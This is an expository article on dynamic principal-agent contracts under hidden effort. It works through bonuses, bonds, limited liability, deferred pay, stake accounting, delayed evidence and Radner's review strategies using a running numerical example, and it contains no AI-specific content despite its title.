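# Dynamic contracts for hidden effort: deferred pay, staged transfer of control, and delegation to AI agents

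## What is the problem, and why does the agent's wealth matter?

A dynamic contract for hidden effort is an agreement, usually lasting several periods, between a principal who wants a task done and an agent who does it. The agent may be a person or a firm. Effort is a burden to the agent, and the principal sees only the results, which also depend on luck. Over a long relationship, the principal can hold back pay, which the agent forfeits if the results are poor, and can hand over authority in steps, so that the agent always has something left to lose. Harris and Raviv (1979) gave examples of the underlying problem between owners and managers, between governments and contractors, and between insurers and the people they insure.

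Most of the theory builds on a one-period model in which the agent works once, a result appears and the principal pays. If the agent does not mind risk and has enough money to lose, the principal can get hidden effort for no more than she would pay if she could see it. She has to pay extra if the agent has no money, and sometimes she decides the effort is not worth the price.

### Terms

Hidden effort, which economists also call *moral hazard*, means that the agent's effort affects results but the principal sees only the results. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, point out that this is a problem only when the agent's interests conflict with the principal's and results depend partly on chance. An agent who shared the principal's aims would need no incentives, and if effort determined results with certainty, the principal could infer the effort from the results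 and pay for it directly. A hidden type, by contrast, is a lasting fact about the agent, such as its ability or its aims, that the principal cannot see.

The first-best is the outcome the parties could reach if effort were observable and they could write it into the contract. When effort is hidden, a workable contract must satisfy two constraints. The participation constraint requires that the agent do at least as well by signing as by taking its next-best option, called its outside option. The incentive constraint requires that the agent do at least as well by working as by shirking. Often the contract must also satisfy limited liability (or the wealth constraint), which means the agent cannot pay more than it owns. If it owns nothing, every payment to it must be zero or more. Agency rent is what the agent earns above its outside option because its effort is hidden and it cannot pay up front.

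Contracts that run over time require four more definitions. The discount factor is the value today of one unit received next period, a number between 0 and 1; at 0.9, a payment of 10 next year is worth 9 now. The agent's stake, or promised value, is the expected value of what the contract still promises it, net of future effort costs. Decision rights, or control, are the authority to choose actions or projects without the principal's approval. Commitment is the principal's ability to bind herself to future payments or transfers of control. In a one-period example, there is no discounting, and one can assume that a court enforces the contract.

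### A task worth 50

Suppose a task succeeds with probability 0.9 if the agent works and 0.5 if it shirks. Working costs the agent 10. Success is worth 50 to the principal and failure 0. The agent's outside option is 0, and both sides are risk-neutral, so they value a gamble at its average payoff. The principal makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

If the principal could observe effort, she would pay the agent 10 on condition that it worked. The task would yield 0.9 × 50 = 45 on average, and she would keep the entire surplus of 35. Without effort, the task would yield 0.5 × 50 = 25 on average. Effort therefore adds 20 in expected value at a cost of 10, so the first-best outcome includes it.

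Once effort is hidden, a flat wage of 10 achieves nothing, because the agent collects it either way. Pay has to depend on the result. Let the agent own nothing, so that the least it can receive after a failure is zero. The principal has no reason to pay more than that, since any reward for failure costs her money and weakens the motive to work. She promises a bonus *b* for success, and the incentive constraint is

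0.9*b* − 10 ≥ 0.5*b*,

which gives 0.4*b* ≥ 10, or *b* ≥ 25. The smallest bonus that induces work is 25. (At exactly 25 the agent is indifferent, and the usual convention is that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers.) The expected wage is 0.9 × 25 = 22.5. Subtract the effort cost of 10 and the agent is left with 12.5, which is pure rent, because its next-best option is worth nothing.

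An agent that shirks still succeeds half the time, so it collects 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 on average. The principal has to leave a working agent at least as well off, which is why the rent is 12.5. In general, with success probabilities *p*₁ under effort and *p*₀ under shirking and an effort cost *c*, the bonus is *c*/(*p*₁ − *p*₀) and the rent is *p*₀*c*/(*p*₁ − *p*₀). Laffont and Martimort derive this formula for an agent without wealth. The rent depends heavily on how well results reveal effort. If a shirker succeeded only one time in ten, the bonus would fall to 12.5 and the rent to 1.25.

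The Lucky Executive Game in Rasmusen's *Further Topics in Moral Hazard* (2005) uses the same probabilities and effort cost, but success brings the corporation 400. The executive again gets 25 for success and nothing for failure. After the cost of effort, that is worth an expected 12.5, more than the 5 the executive could earn elsewhere. The corporation also gains, with an expected profit of 337.5, compared with 195 if it settled for low effort. Rasmusen links the result to the "efficiency wage", a wage higher than needed to attract workers. Outsiders queue for such jobs, and the employer turns away those who offer to do them for less.

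If the task is worth only 50, the principal keeps 45 − 22.5 = 22.5 when she pays for effort and 25 when she pays nothing and lets the agent shirk. She therefore chooses to do without the effort, although it would have raised the joint surplus by 10. She knows which contract would produce effort, but the rent it gives the agent makes it less profitable for her than paying nothing.

If success is worth 100 to the principal, she keeps 90 − 22.5 = 67.5 on average when the agent works, compared with 50 when the agent doesn't, so she offers the bonus and the agent works. Total surplus is 80, the same as if she could observe the agent's effort, but the agent gets 12.5 of it.

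"Reaching the first-best" can therefore mean two things. It can mean *efficient effort*, where the agent works whenever the gain from its work exceeds the cost, or it can mean that the principal *keeps the whole surplus*, as she would under full observation. The contract for the task worth 100 achieves efficient effort but leaves the principal 12.5 short of the whole surplus. Her preferred contract for the task worth 50 achieves neither. She benefits from inducing effort only when success is worth more than 56.25, the value at which the gain from effort (0.4 times the value of success) equals the expected wage of 22.5. Effort is socially worthwhile from a value of 25 upward, so she forgoes efficient effort on every task worth between 25 and 56.25.

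*The cost of moral hazard and limited liability in the principal-agent problem* proves that, if better results are always stronger evidence of effort, the ratio of the efficient surplus to the surplus under the principal's preferred contract can be as large as the number of effort levels, but no larger. With two effort levels, at most half the efficient surplus is lost. In the running example, the ratio is 35 to 25, or 1.4. With that example's probabilities, the ratio cannot exceed about 1.44, whatever the task is worth. It approaches 2 only when an agent who shirks almost never succeeds.

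### What the agent's money buys

The agent's rent shrinks if it has some savings. Suppose it owns 12.5 and hands this over at the start as a bond, which it forfeits if results are bad. The principal pays 25 after a success, which is the bond plus another 12.5, and keeps the bond after a failure. The gap between success and failure is still 25, so the agent still has just enough reason to work. Its expected receipts of 22.5 just cover the bond and the cost of effort, so it earns no rent. Effort is efficient and the principal keeps the whole surplus of 35, even though she never sees the agent work.

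The agent could also buy the task outright for 35 and keep whatever it yields. If the agent works, it expects 45 − 10 − 35 = 0. If it shirks, it expects 25 − 35 = −10, so this time it strictly prefers to work. Laffont and Martimort describe this as selling the property rights over the firm to the agent at a price equal to the expected profit. Decision rights pass to the agent along with the income, because a principal who has her 35 and no further claim on the results has no reason to approve or forbid anything.

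Both remedies reach the first-best in both senses, but the outright purchase takes nearly three times as much money. The agent will work if it receives 25 more for success than for failure, whereas an owner receives 50 more. Each extra unit the agent receives on success is worth 0.9 to it on average, and the principal has to collect that 0.9 in advance or give it away. The extra 25 units therefore raise the entry price by 22.5, from 12.5 to 35. The difference grows with the value of success. When success is worth 100, the price of ownership rises to 80, while the bond stays at 12.5 because it depends only on the effort cost and the two probabilities.

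| Contract (success worth 50) | Agent pays at start | Agent receives on success | Agent's expected gain if it works | Agent's expected gain if it shirks | Principal's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus, no effort | 0 | 0 | −10 | 0 | 25 |
| Bonus, agent has no wealth | 0 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 22.5 |
| Bonus, agent puts up 5 | 5 | 25 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 27.5 |
| Bond of 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 35 |
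| Outright purchase | 35 | 50 | 0 | −10 | 35 |

If the agent can put up wealth of *w*, with *w* below 12.5, it earns a rent of 12.5 − *w* and the principal keeps 22.5 + *w*. The principal gets 25 without effort, so she will pay for effort if the agent has at least 2.5. In this example, the agent needs wealth of 2.5 for the contract to produce efficient effort, 12.5 for the principal to keep the full surplus, and 35 to buy ownership for cash.

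The agent can borrow the rest of the purchase price only if it has enough money of its own. Georgiadis, in *Debt Contracts & Credit Rationing*, calculates how much a borrower needs before a competitive lender will finance a project whose success depends on hidden effort. For a price of 35, his formula gives 12.5, the same as the bond. An agent with 12.5 borrows 22.5 and promises to repay 25 if the project succeeds. After repayment it keeps 25, just enough to motivate it to work, and the lender breaks even on average.

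An agent with only 10 has to borrow 25, and a lender who expects effort would ask for about 27.8 back. That leaves the agent 22.2 on success, which is too little to motivate effort, so it would shirk, default half the time, and the lender would lose money. Charging more interest would only shrink the agent's share further. Georgiadis calls this outcome credit rationing: no loan on any terms both induces effort and repays the lender. An agent can therefore borrow its way to formal ownership only if it already has enough money to post the bond.

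Rasmusen notes that the contractors who built the San Francisco subway system had to post performance bonds of 100 percent, and that surety companies will bond a contractor for five to twenty times its net worth, charging 0.6 percent of the bond per year. He adds that bonds are impractical for poor workers, so a company might prefer to hire rich people. A poor agent with a longer contract can sometimes offer deferred pay instead of a bond, using wages it has earned but not yet received.

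### Limited liability beyond the simple case

A task that either succeeds or fails is too simple to show what form the contract should take. If success is worth 50 and failure nothing, a bonus of 25, a half share of the proceeds and a debt of 25 repayable out of the proceeds all leave the agent with 25 after success and nothing after failure. These contracts pay the agent differently when results can take many values. For an agent with no wealth and a choice between working and shirking, Laffont and Martimort show that the cheapest contract pays a reward only at the result that is the strongest evidence of effort. This contract is hard to recommend in practice because the agent would have a strong incentive to manipulate the accounts to show that result.

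Robert Innes addressed the problem in his 1990 paper *Limited Liability and Incentive Contracting with Ex-ante Action Choices*. In the version that Georgiadis derives, a risk-neutral entrepreneur raises money from a risk-neutral investor and promises a repayment for each possible level of profit, which can never exceed the profit itself. Higher profits are stronger evidence of effort, a condition known as the monotone likelihood ratio property. Since nobody can fine the entrepreneur for low profits, the strongest incentive comes from rewarding only high ones. The investor therefore takes the entire profit if it falls below some cutoff and nothing if it is higher.

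A contract with such a cutoff invites cheating. An entrepreneur whose profit was just short of the cutoff would borrow secretly, report a higher profit, escape the repayment and pay the loan back later. An investor who saw profits heading over the cutoff would gain by sabotaging the project. Innes therefore required that repayments never fall as profits rise. Under that requirement the best contract is ordinary debt, in which the investor receives all profits up to a fixed sum and the entrepreneur keeps the rest. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb give the same two conditions for this result: limited liability and a payoff to investors that never falls as output rises.

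Debt does not restore the first-best if there is a real chance of default. Some of the benefit of extra effort then goes to the lender through fewer and smaller defaults, and the entrepreneur has no reason to take that part into account. The more of their own money the entrepreneur puts in, the smaller the debt and the less of the benefit goes to the lender.

In later work, the exact shape of the contract depends on the assumptions. *The form of incentive contracts* (2012) derives debt when the return to incentives rises with the state of the world and a capped bonus when it falls. *Moral Hazard with Bounded Payments* (2008) finds that under limited liability or a minimum wage, the cheapest way to induce a given effort is an option-like contract. *Capacity Constraints in Principal-Agent Problems* (2024) derives debt combined with some outside equity when the contract faces a capacity constraint.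 The optimality of debt is therefore too sensitive to the assumptions to rely on heavily. The limited-liability models do share a floor under the agent's pay, which forces the principal to motivate by reward.

Sappington (1983), in *Limited liability contracts between principal and agent*, had already studied an agent that learns something useful after signing. When the two sides sign, they are equally uncertain about how productive the agent's effort will be. The agent then finds out, but the principal does not. Without a limit on liability, the solution is again a sale, in which the agent pays a fixed sum whatever happens and keeps all it produces. In bad states this leaves the agent worse off than if it had never signed, so the contract holds only if something stops the agent from quitting. Sappington assumed that the agent can quit without penalty. He proved that the principal then chooses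 a contract under which output is efficient only in the most productive state, and perhaps in some very unproductive states where it is best to produce nothing. In every other state the agent produces too little.

The working-paper version, Sappington's *Limited Liability Contracts*, gives an example with two states. Efficient output is 0.5 in the poor state, which costs the agent 0.25 to produce, and 2 in the good state, which costs 1. If the principal wants efficient output in both states, she pays 0.25 for an output of 0.5. But producing 0.5 in the good state costs the agent only about 0.06, so it could do that, claim the state was poor and keep about 0.19. To prevent this, the principal has to add about 0.19 to the payment for an output of 2.

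The principal does better by asking for less output in the poor state. When the two states are equally likely, she does best to ask for an output of about 0.29 there and pay about 0.08 for it. The agent then gains only 0.06 by pretending that the state is poor, so the payment for the large output falls from 1.19 to 1.06 and the principal's expected gain rises from 0.53 to 0.57. She gives up some output to lower the agent's rent, just as she gave up effort in the task worth 50.

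Sappington also varied the maximum loss that the agent can be made to bear. As this limit rises, output in every state moves toward its efficient level, and a high enough limit restores the first-best outcome. He noted that posting a bond when the contract is signed would also restore it, but only if the agent can afford the bond. Insurance from a third party does not help, because an insurer who knows no more than the principal could profit only from a policy that the principal would already have found profitable to include in the contract. Competition among agents before signing does not remove the inefficiency either, since the winner still signs a contract of the same form.

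### Why a rich agent may not be enough

Everything so far has assumed a risk-neutral agent. A risk-averse agent values a gamble at less than its average payoff, and for such an agent wealth does not remove the problem. To share risk efficiently, a risk-neutral principal would bear all of it and pay a steady wage, but the agent would then have no reason to work. Any contract that motivates the agent exposes it to luck, and the principal has to compensate it for that. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, proved that the best available contract is then strictly worse than the first-best. In his example of a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine is likely to keep running, effort is 1 in the first-best and only 1/2 under the best contract that depends on running time alone. The loss can be small. Laffont and Martimort give a formula for one family of preferences,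 and for a mildly risk-averse agent (a coefficient of 0.02 in their notation) it puts the cost of inducing effort in the running example at about 11.6, against 11 if effort were visible. Holmstrom also notes an exception, which he credits to Frøystein Gjesdal: if some results can occur only when the agent has shirked, the principal can attach a severe penalty to those results and pay the first-best wage otherwise. An agent that works never suffers the penalty, so it bears no extra risk. But the penalty must be large enough to deter shirking, and an agent with little wealth may not be able to pay it.

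## How does deferred pay stand in for wealth the agent lacks?

Wages the principal holds back can replace a bond. *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) applies a version of this idea to officials who might take bribes. A government sets a wage for each of two periods and sometimes catches an official who has taken a bribe. The job must be worth enough that the risk of losing it outweighs the bribe. If a bribe is worth 100, the official keeps it even if caught, and the government catches and dismisses one bribe-taker in five, then the job must be worth at least 500 more than the official's next-best option. Such wages are expensive, but the government can recover the cost by charging an entrance fee for the post.

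An entrance fee is a form of bond, and a poor official cannot pay it. Edward Lazear argued in papers of 1979 and 1981 that a firm can instead pay workers less than they produce when they are young and more when they are old. Suppose a worker produces 50 a year for forty years, and the firm pays him 40 a year for the first twenty years and 60 a year for the rest. Ignoring interest, his total pay equals his total output. After twenty years, however, the firm is holding 200 of his money, which he can recover only by keeping his job. In Lazear's account, such a worker is reluctant to shirk because, if dismissed, he would lose future rewards far above his alternatives. Kevin Lang describes the low early wages as a bond that the firm returns through high later wages.

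Deferred pay can also keep workers in a job too long. A worker who earns 60 and produces 50 wants to stay even if his time is worth 55 elsewhere. According to Lang's summary, Lazear saw mandatory retirement and fixed hours as parts of the same efficient contract, because the wage no longer leads workers to stop at the efficient time. Lazear (1983), in *Pensions as Severance Pay*, adds that a well-chosen severance payment can induce such workers to leave at the efficient time.

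### The first day

On his first day, the worker in Lazear's model has not yet deferred any pay, so he loses nothing if he is dismissed. Akerlof and Katz (1989), in *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles*, used this point to show that rising wages are not a perfect substitute for an up-front bond, contrary to what several economists had argued.

They use "trust fund" to mean the money the worker would forfeit if caught shirking. It equals what he could have earned elsewhere minus what the firm has paid him so far, plus interest. Let shirking be worth *v* per year to the worker, and let *p* be the yearly rate at which the firm catches a shirker. By shirking for a short time *dt*, he gains *v dt* and runs a risk *p dt* of losing the whole fund. The *dt* cancels, so he works only if the fund is at least *v*/*p*. The fund must be this large before he will work even for an hour, but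 it grows only gradually as the firm withholds pay. Even if the firm pays nothing until retirement, the worker shirks until the fund reaches *v*/*p*.

The firm can avoid the wait by promising a premium on top of the going wage. Suppose the worker could earn 50 a year elsewhere, his career lasts forty years and *v*/*p* is 100. If the firm pays everything at retirement and adds no premium, the fund grows by 50 a year, and the worker shirks for the two years it takes to reach 100. The firm then pays 2,000 for 38 years of work, or 52.63 per year of work. With a premium of 100, the fund starts at 100 and the worker never shirks, so the firm pays 2,100 for forty years of work, or 52.50 per year. Akerlof and Katz prove that in their basic model the full premium of *v*/*p* always costs the firm least.

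With these numbers the premium wins by only 0.13 a year, so changes in the assumptions can reverse the result. Akerlof and Katz consider several such changes. If productivity grows fast enough with age, the firm loses little by letting young workers shirk while their funds build up. The same can happen if shirkers still produce something and will accept zero wages for long enough. But if workers become more productive only by working, early shirking is costly and the premium is worth paying again. A worker whom other employers would shun after a dismissal needs a smaller fund, because the stigma also deters shirking. When the stigma costs him more than *v*/*p*, the firm needs no premium at all. A weaker conclusion than the theorem holds more generally. When the agent cannot pay up front and has no reputation to lose, the principal must either give it a rent or put up with shirking at the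 start.

The premium's size does not depend on how long the career lasts. Akerlof and Katz treat it as a fixed cost, so the firm does best to spread it over as many working years as possible.

### Keeping account of the stake

Their honest worker never loses his job, because the firm dismisses only people it has caught shirking. In the running example, the principal sees results but not shirking, and an agent that works still fails one time in ten. Any contract that punishes failure will therefore sometimes punish an agent that did nothing wrong, and the principal needs a way to decide how much to punish each failure after a long and mixed record.

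After ten periods there are 1,024 possible records of success and failure, and a contract could in principle treat each one differently. *On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting*, by Stephen Spear and Sanjay Srivastava (1987), showed that the principal can replace the whole record with a single number, the agent's stake, which is the value of what the contract still promises it. If each result depends only on the effort just made, two agents with the same stake face the same prospects even if their records differ. Any way of continuing the contract that is best for the principal with one agent is then also best with the other, so she only has to decide how the stake changes after each result.

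In the running example two conditions settle this. Let the stake be *W* before the agent works, *W*ₛ after a success and *W*ᶠ after a failure. With no discounting, the contract keeps its promise if

0.9*W*ₛ + 0.1*W*ᶠ − 10 = *W*.

The agent has just enough reason to work if success is worth 25 more to it than failure, as in the one-period contract, so

*W*ₛ − *W*ᶠ = 25.

Solving the two together gives *W*ₛ = *W* + 12.5 and *W*ᶠ = *W* − 12.5, so the stake rises by 12.5 after a success and falls by 12.5 after a failure. On average it rises by 10 in each period of work, which repays the agent for its effort.

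Limited liability sets the floor. An agent with no wealth can never have a stake below zero, since it could always walk away with nothing. It will therefore work only if its stake is at least 12.5, enough to absorb one failure. A principal who wants effort in the first period has to start the stake at 12.5, and because the agent has paid nothing in, the 12.5 is a gift. It is the same rent as in the one-period contract and plays the part of Akerlof and Katz's premium. When the stake reaches 0, the agent has nothing left to lose and the principal dismisses it. (With a positive discount rate the arithmetic changes, and so does the level of the stake at which the threat of dismissal ends.)

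### One rent at risk many times

In a two-period example, the agent starts with a stake of 12.5. If it fails in the first period, which happens one time in ten, its stake falls to 0, and the principal goes without the agent's effort in the second period and gets 25. If it succeeds, its stake rises to 25 and it works again. At the end the agent receives its stake in cash, which is 37.5 after two successes, 12.5 after a success and then a failure, and nothing after a first-period failure, whatever happens in the second period.

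The first period yields a surplus of 35. The second yields 35 with probability 0.9 and 25 with probability 0.1, or 34 on average. The principal keeps 56.5 of the expected total of 69, after the agent's rent of 12.5. She would get 50 by never paying for effort and 70 at the first-best. Motivating the agent is therefore worthwhile over two periods, although it was not for a single period.

Offering the one-period bonus twice would have left the principal with 22.5 per period, or 45 in all, which is less than she would keep by doing nothing. Paying both bonuses at the end would not help if each still depended only on its own period's result, because the agent would have the same reasons to work and the principal would pay the same amount. She saves money only when a failure in the first period also removes the agent's chance of a rent in the second.

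The principal can also pay out the same contract by giving the agent 12.5 immediately after a first success and offering the ordinary bonus of 25 for the second period. The chance to earn that bonus is worth 12.5 to the agent, so a first success is worth 25 in total, which is the incentive it needs in the first period. Half of that incentive comes from a rent that the principal was going to pay anyway.

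Over a longer contract, the stake of an agent that works tends to rise, which makes losing the job less likely. Let *q* be the chance that the stake ever falls 12.5 below its present level. It does so on the next task with probability 0.1. Otherwise it rises one step and would then have to fall two, which has probability *q*². So *q* = 0.1 + 0.9*q*², and the relevant solution is 1/9. An agent that always works therefore has at most a 1/9 chance of ever losing its job, however long the contract runs. Nearly all of that risk comes from the first task, where a single failure is enough to end the job.

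If the principal can replace a dismissed agent at no cost, effort never has to stop. Each new agent needs a fresh stake of 12.5, but she will need a second agent at most one time in nine, a third at most one time in 81, and so on. Her total loss compared with the first-best is at most

12.5 × (1 + 1/9 + 1/81 + …) = 12.5 × 9/8 ≈ 14.1.

This limit does not grow with the number of periods. Over ten periods the principal gets about 336 of the 350 available. If she cannot replace a dismissed agent and has to do without effort afterwards, she gets about 328.

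| Arrangement (success worth 50, no discounting) | One period | Two periods | Ten periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-best | 35 | 70 | 350 |
| No bonus, no effort | 25 | 50 | 250 |
| A separate bonus of 25 each period | 22.5 | 45 | 225 |
| One stake, no replacement after dismissal | 22.5 | 56.5 | about 328 |
| One stake, costless replacement | 22.5 | 56.5 | about 336 |

(The last two rows agree over two periods because a new agent for the final period would cost 12.5 in rent and add only 10 to the surplus.)

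Part of the gain comes from the threat of dismissal and part from leaving the agent's earnings in the account. Suppose the principal paid out 12.5 after every success, so the stake always returned to 12.5. The agent would still have enough reason to work but would always be one failure away from dismissal. Over ten periods the principal would hire 1.9 agents on average instead of about 1.1, and her loss would be nearly 24 instead of 14. An agent with money in its account can fail once or twice and keep its job, so the principal avoids paying a newcomer's rent.

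She can pay out part of the stake before the end. An agent with *n* periods left and a stake of 12.5*n* could fail every time without the stake falling below zero, so she can release anything above that amount immediately. For example, after five successes in a row the stake is 75. With five periods left, she needs to hold back only 62.5 and can release the other 12.5. From then on she gets the first-best outcome in every period, because the stake the agent has earned replaces the bond of 12.5 per period that a rich agent could have posted from the start.

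All of this depends on the principal's commitment to the contract. By the end she may owe an agent far more than any single bonus, so she would save money by declaring a success a failure. She may also be tempted to forgive a failure. After a first failure with nine periods left, she would benefit considerably from giving the same agent a new stake of 12.5, but an agent that expected forgiveness would have had less reason to work. Hiring a different agent gets her the effort without rewarding the one that failed.

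Akerlof and Katz also considered jobs that differ in how easily the firm can monitor them. The firm does best to start workers in easily monitored jobs and move them to more responsible ones once their trust funds have grown. If it has enough productive jobs that it can monitor at no cost, it can avoid the premium, because the fund fills up while the worker has no opportunity to shirk. In another extension, the firm chooses how closely to monitor workers and watches them less late in their careers, when they have more to lose.

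### Waiting for better evidence

The stake calculation assumes that each result depends only on the agent's latest effort and that the principal sees the result at once. Much work doesn't fit these assumptions. A lender learns over the life of a loan whether the loan officer was careful, and a bank may find out how good its risk management was only in a crisis. In such cases the principal has a reason to defer pay even if the agent acts only once, because she will know more later about what the agent did.

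*Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2019) isolates this reason. The agent chooses high or low effort once, at the start, and signals about that choice arrive over time. Both sides are risk-neutral, and the agent has limited liability. The agent is also more impatient than the principal, so a late payment that the agent values at 1 costs the principal more than 1.

They measure evidence by a form of the likelihood ratio. A record of signals has a score of 1 minus the ratio of its probability under low effort to its probability under high effort. A score of 1 means a shirker could never have produced the record, and a score of 0 means the record carries no information about effort. As in the one-period case, the cheapest contract pays only for the record with the highest score at the payment date. Expected pay, as the agent values it, must then be at least the extra cost of high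 effort divided by that score. In the running example, a success scores 1 − 0.5/0.9, or 4/9, and 10 divided by 4/9 gives 22.5, the expected wage found earlier.

The highest available score never falls over time. The principal sees the whole history of signals and could ignore the later ones, so extra signals cannot leave her worse informed. When the agent has made the high effort, the score is a martingale, meaning that its expected future value always equals its present value. As the possible scores spread out around an unchanged average, the highest of them rises or stays the same.

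To see what the principal gains by delaying pay, suppose the agent chooses once whether to work, at a cost of 10, and this choice affects several later results, one a year. Each result is a success with probability 0.9 if the agent worked and 0.5 if it shirked, independently of the others. The principal pays only if every result up to the payment date is a success. Each year she waits after the first result adds 10 percent to her cost of giving the agent the same value.

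| Results seen before payment | Chance that all succeed if the agent worked | Chance if it shirked | Value of pay to the agent | Agent's rent | Cost to the principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 22.5 | 12.5 | 22.5 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 14.5 | 4.5 | 15.9 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.125 | 12.1 | 2.1 | 14.6 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.0625 | 11.1 | 1.1 | 14.7 |

The second result cuts the rent by almost two thirds. Waiting for the fourth would cost more than the better evidence is worth, so the principal pays after the third. Inderst and Opp prove more generally that when the agent's outside option is low, one payment date is enough, and it is the date at which the best score, discounted for the agent's extra impatience, is highest.

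When the agent has a good outside option, the pay package has to be worth a fixed amount to attract the agent, and better evidence no longer lets the principal cut it. She then wants only as much evidence as the incentive constraint requires, at the lowest cost of waiting. Inderst and Opp show that she needs at most two payment dates. If the agent in the table could earn 5 elsewhere, the package would have to be worth 15. The cheapest package delivers a tenth of that value after a first success and the rest after two successes. The early payment mainly makes the job attractive at little cost in delay, and the late one provides most of the incentive. On average, pay therefore comes sooner when the agent has a better outside option and later when effort is more costly to the agent.

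A mixed record can be better evidence of effort than a string of successes. In one of the paper's examples, an action that is good in the long run succeeds with probability 1/3 at the first date and 5/9 at the second, while the short-sighted alternative succeeds with probability 1/2 at both. After two dates, the strongest evidence for the long-run action is a failure followed by a success, so a contract that paid at the second date would reward only that record.

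A contract that pays for a single record is as open to manipulation as its one-period counterpart, and it may require a very large payment in a rare event. When Inderst and Opp cap how fast the principal can pay, she rewards a range of good records over a range of dates, and the score the agent needs rises with time. The principal also spreads payments over more dates and results when the agent is risk-averse. So the two-date result holds only under risk neutrality with no such cap. The benefit of waiting for evidence does not depend on either assumption.

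### A deposit made of wages

Inderst and Opp point out that when an agent acts repeatedly, late rewards can be useful even if the principal observes every action immediately, because one reward at the end motivates all the actions before it. *Dynamic Reward Design* (Liu 2026) studies such a problem. The principal can see whether the agent works but not the agent's cost of working, which varies independently across periods. The model is therefore related to hidden-effort models but is not one of them. Both have limited liability, so the principal must find something the agent can lose.

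Liu begins with an agent that can pay a deposit. The agent's cost of working tomorrow may be anything from 0 to 10 dollars, with an average of 5. Today the principal offers a wage of 5 dollars and takes a deposit of 100, which she will return if the agent works. A risk-neutral agent accepts because the wage covers its average cost. Even if the cost turns out to be 10, the agent works to get its deposit back. The principal always gets the work and pays only the average cost.

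If the agent can't post a deposit, the principal can use wages the agent has already earned. Suppose there are two periods, work is worth 1.2 to the principal, and the agent's cost of working in each period is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In a single period, the principal's best wage would be 0.6, and the agent would work 60 percent of the time. If the agent works in the first period, the principal can withhold the 0.6 and promise 1.1 for working in the second, which is the 0.6 she owes plus the average cost of 0.5. The agent is then certain to work, because 1.1 is more than the highest possible cost, and the principal pays only 0.5 more than she already owed.

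In Liu's three-period example, the agent's cost of working in a period lies between 1 and 2 dollars, and the work is worth 2 to the principal. If she posts the best single-period wage, 1.5, in every period, her expected profit is 0.75. The best contract without lotteries raises it to 1.01. At the end, that contract pays 4.82 to an agent that worked in all three periods, 2.76 to one that started in the second and continued, and 1.14 to one that worked only in the last. It pays nothing for any other pattern, such as working in the first and third periods but not the second. Under these payments, the agent starts at once if its first-period cost is below about 1.78, which happens 78 percent of the time.

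Most of the improvement comes from using withheld wages as a deposit, and very little comes from the choice of starting dates. Liu's formula for a contract that requires work in every period gives a final payment of 5, which would leave the principal with 1.00. She would keep 1.50 if the agent could pay a real deposit, so withheld wages recover only about a third of what she loses over three periods because the agent lacks wealth. The share should grow over a longer contract, because the agent earns its rent only for starting. After that, the principal pays the average cost, and the same deposit secures every later period. Liu notes that Simon Board found a similar pattern in 2011 for a different contracting problem, where the agent earns a rent only on the first trade.

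The agent can go straight from starting work to working every day only if the costs don't vary too much, meaning that the lowest possible cost plus the average is at least as large as the highest. Without that condition, Liu proves that the best contract has two stages. In the first, the agent works on low-cost days and builds up its deposit. In the second, it works every day. Liu compares these stages to a trial period and permanent employment. The principal can pay regular wages during the second stage as long as she keeps holding what the agent earned in the first.

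One step in Liu's proof matches the bookkeeping of the running example. Past costs don't help predict future ones, so only the pay that the principal has promised but not yet delivered connects the agent's past to its future. But Liu's agent can always protect that pay by showing up, whereas an agent in the hidden-effort contract can work in every period and still lose its stake to bad luck. The hidden-effort contract therefore needs a cushion against failure as well as a deposit.

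## How close to the first-best can a long contract come?

Over ten periods without discounting, the principal in the running example gets at least 328 of the 350 she would get if she could see effort. More periods would bring her closer to the first-best, but only if both sides care about the later ones. Much of the theory is therefore about what happens as the discount factor approaches 1, so that the next period matters almost as much as this one. In several well-known models, the gap then shrinks to zero, even when the agent is risk-averse.

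### Judging the agent on its average

Radner (1981), in *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship*, showed that if a relationship lasts a finite but large enough number of periods, the two sides can come close to any efficient arrangement that improves on what they would get in a single period. They can do so with strategies from which neither could gain more than a small amount by deviating. Ariel Rubinstein and Menahem Yaari (1983) carried out a similar analysis of repeated insurance contracts for parties who do not discount the future.

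Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, extended the result to parties who do discount. His principal uses a statistical test, which he compares to a quality-control chart:

1. For a review phase of *R* periods, the principal pays a constant wage, whatever the results.
2. At the end she counts the successes. The agent passes if the count is at least the number she would expect from an agent that worked throughout, less a margin of error *B*.
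3. If the agent passes, a new review begins with a clean slate.
4. If the agent fails, the principal reverts for *M* periods to the contract she would offer in a one-off relationship. Then a new review begins.

Suppose the principal in the running example pays a wage of 12 and reviews the agent every 100 tasks. An agent that works expects 90 successes per review, with a standard deviation of 3. If the margin is 12, the quota is 78, and by Chebyshev's inequality (the bound Radner uses) the chance that an honest agent fails a review is at most 1 in 16. During the penalty phase the principal pays nothing and the agent does not work, so the agent gets 0 per task instead of 2. An agent that always shirked would get 12 per task during reviews and nothing during penalties, so the penalty has to last more than 500 tasks for honest work to be the better choice.

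The margin also allows some shirking. Each shirked task lowers the expected count by 0.4, so the agent could shirk on 30 tasks in 100 and still expect to reach 78. Radner therefore makes the margin grow more slowly than the length of the review, but faster than its square root. If the margin grows with the three-quarter power of the length, a review of 10,000 tasks has a margin of about 379. An honest agent then has at most a 0.6 percent chance of failing, and the margin allows shirking on only 9.5 percent of the tasks.

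A longer review is more accurate, but it also delays the penalty, so an impatient agent cares less about it. Radner therefore chooses the length of the review first and then asks how patient the two sides must be. He shows that both sides can come as close as we like to the efficient arrangement if their discount factors are high enough, though still below 1. The wage in the example can be anything between 10 and 20, the range in which both sides do better than in a one-off relationship. A wage barely above 10 gives the principal nearly the whole surplus of 35 per task, but the agent then has less to lose, so at a wage of 11 the penalty has to last more than 1,000 tasks.

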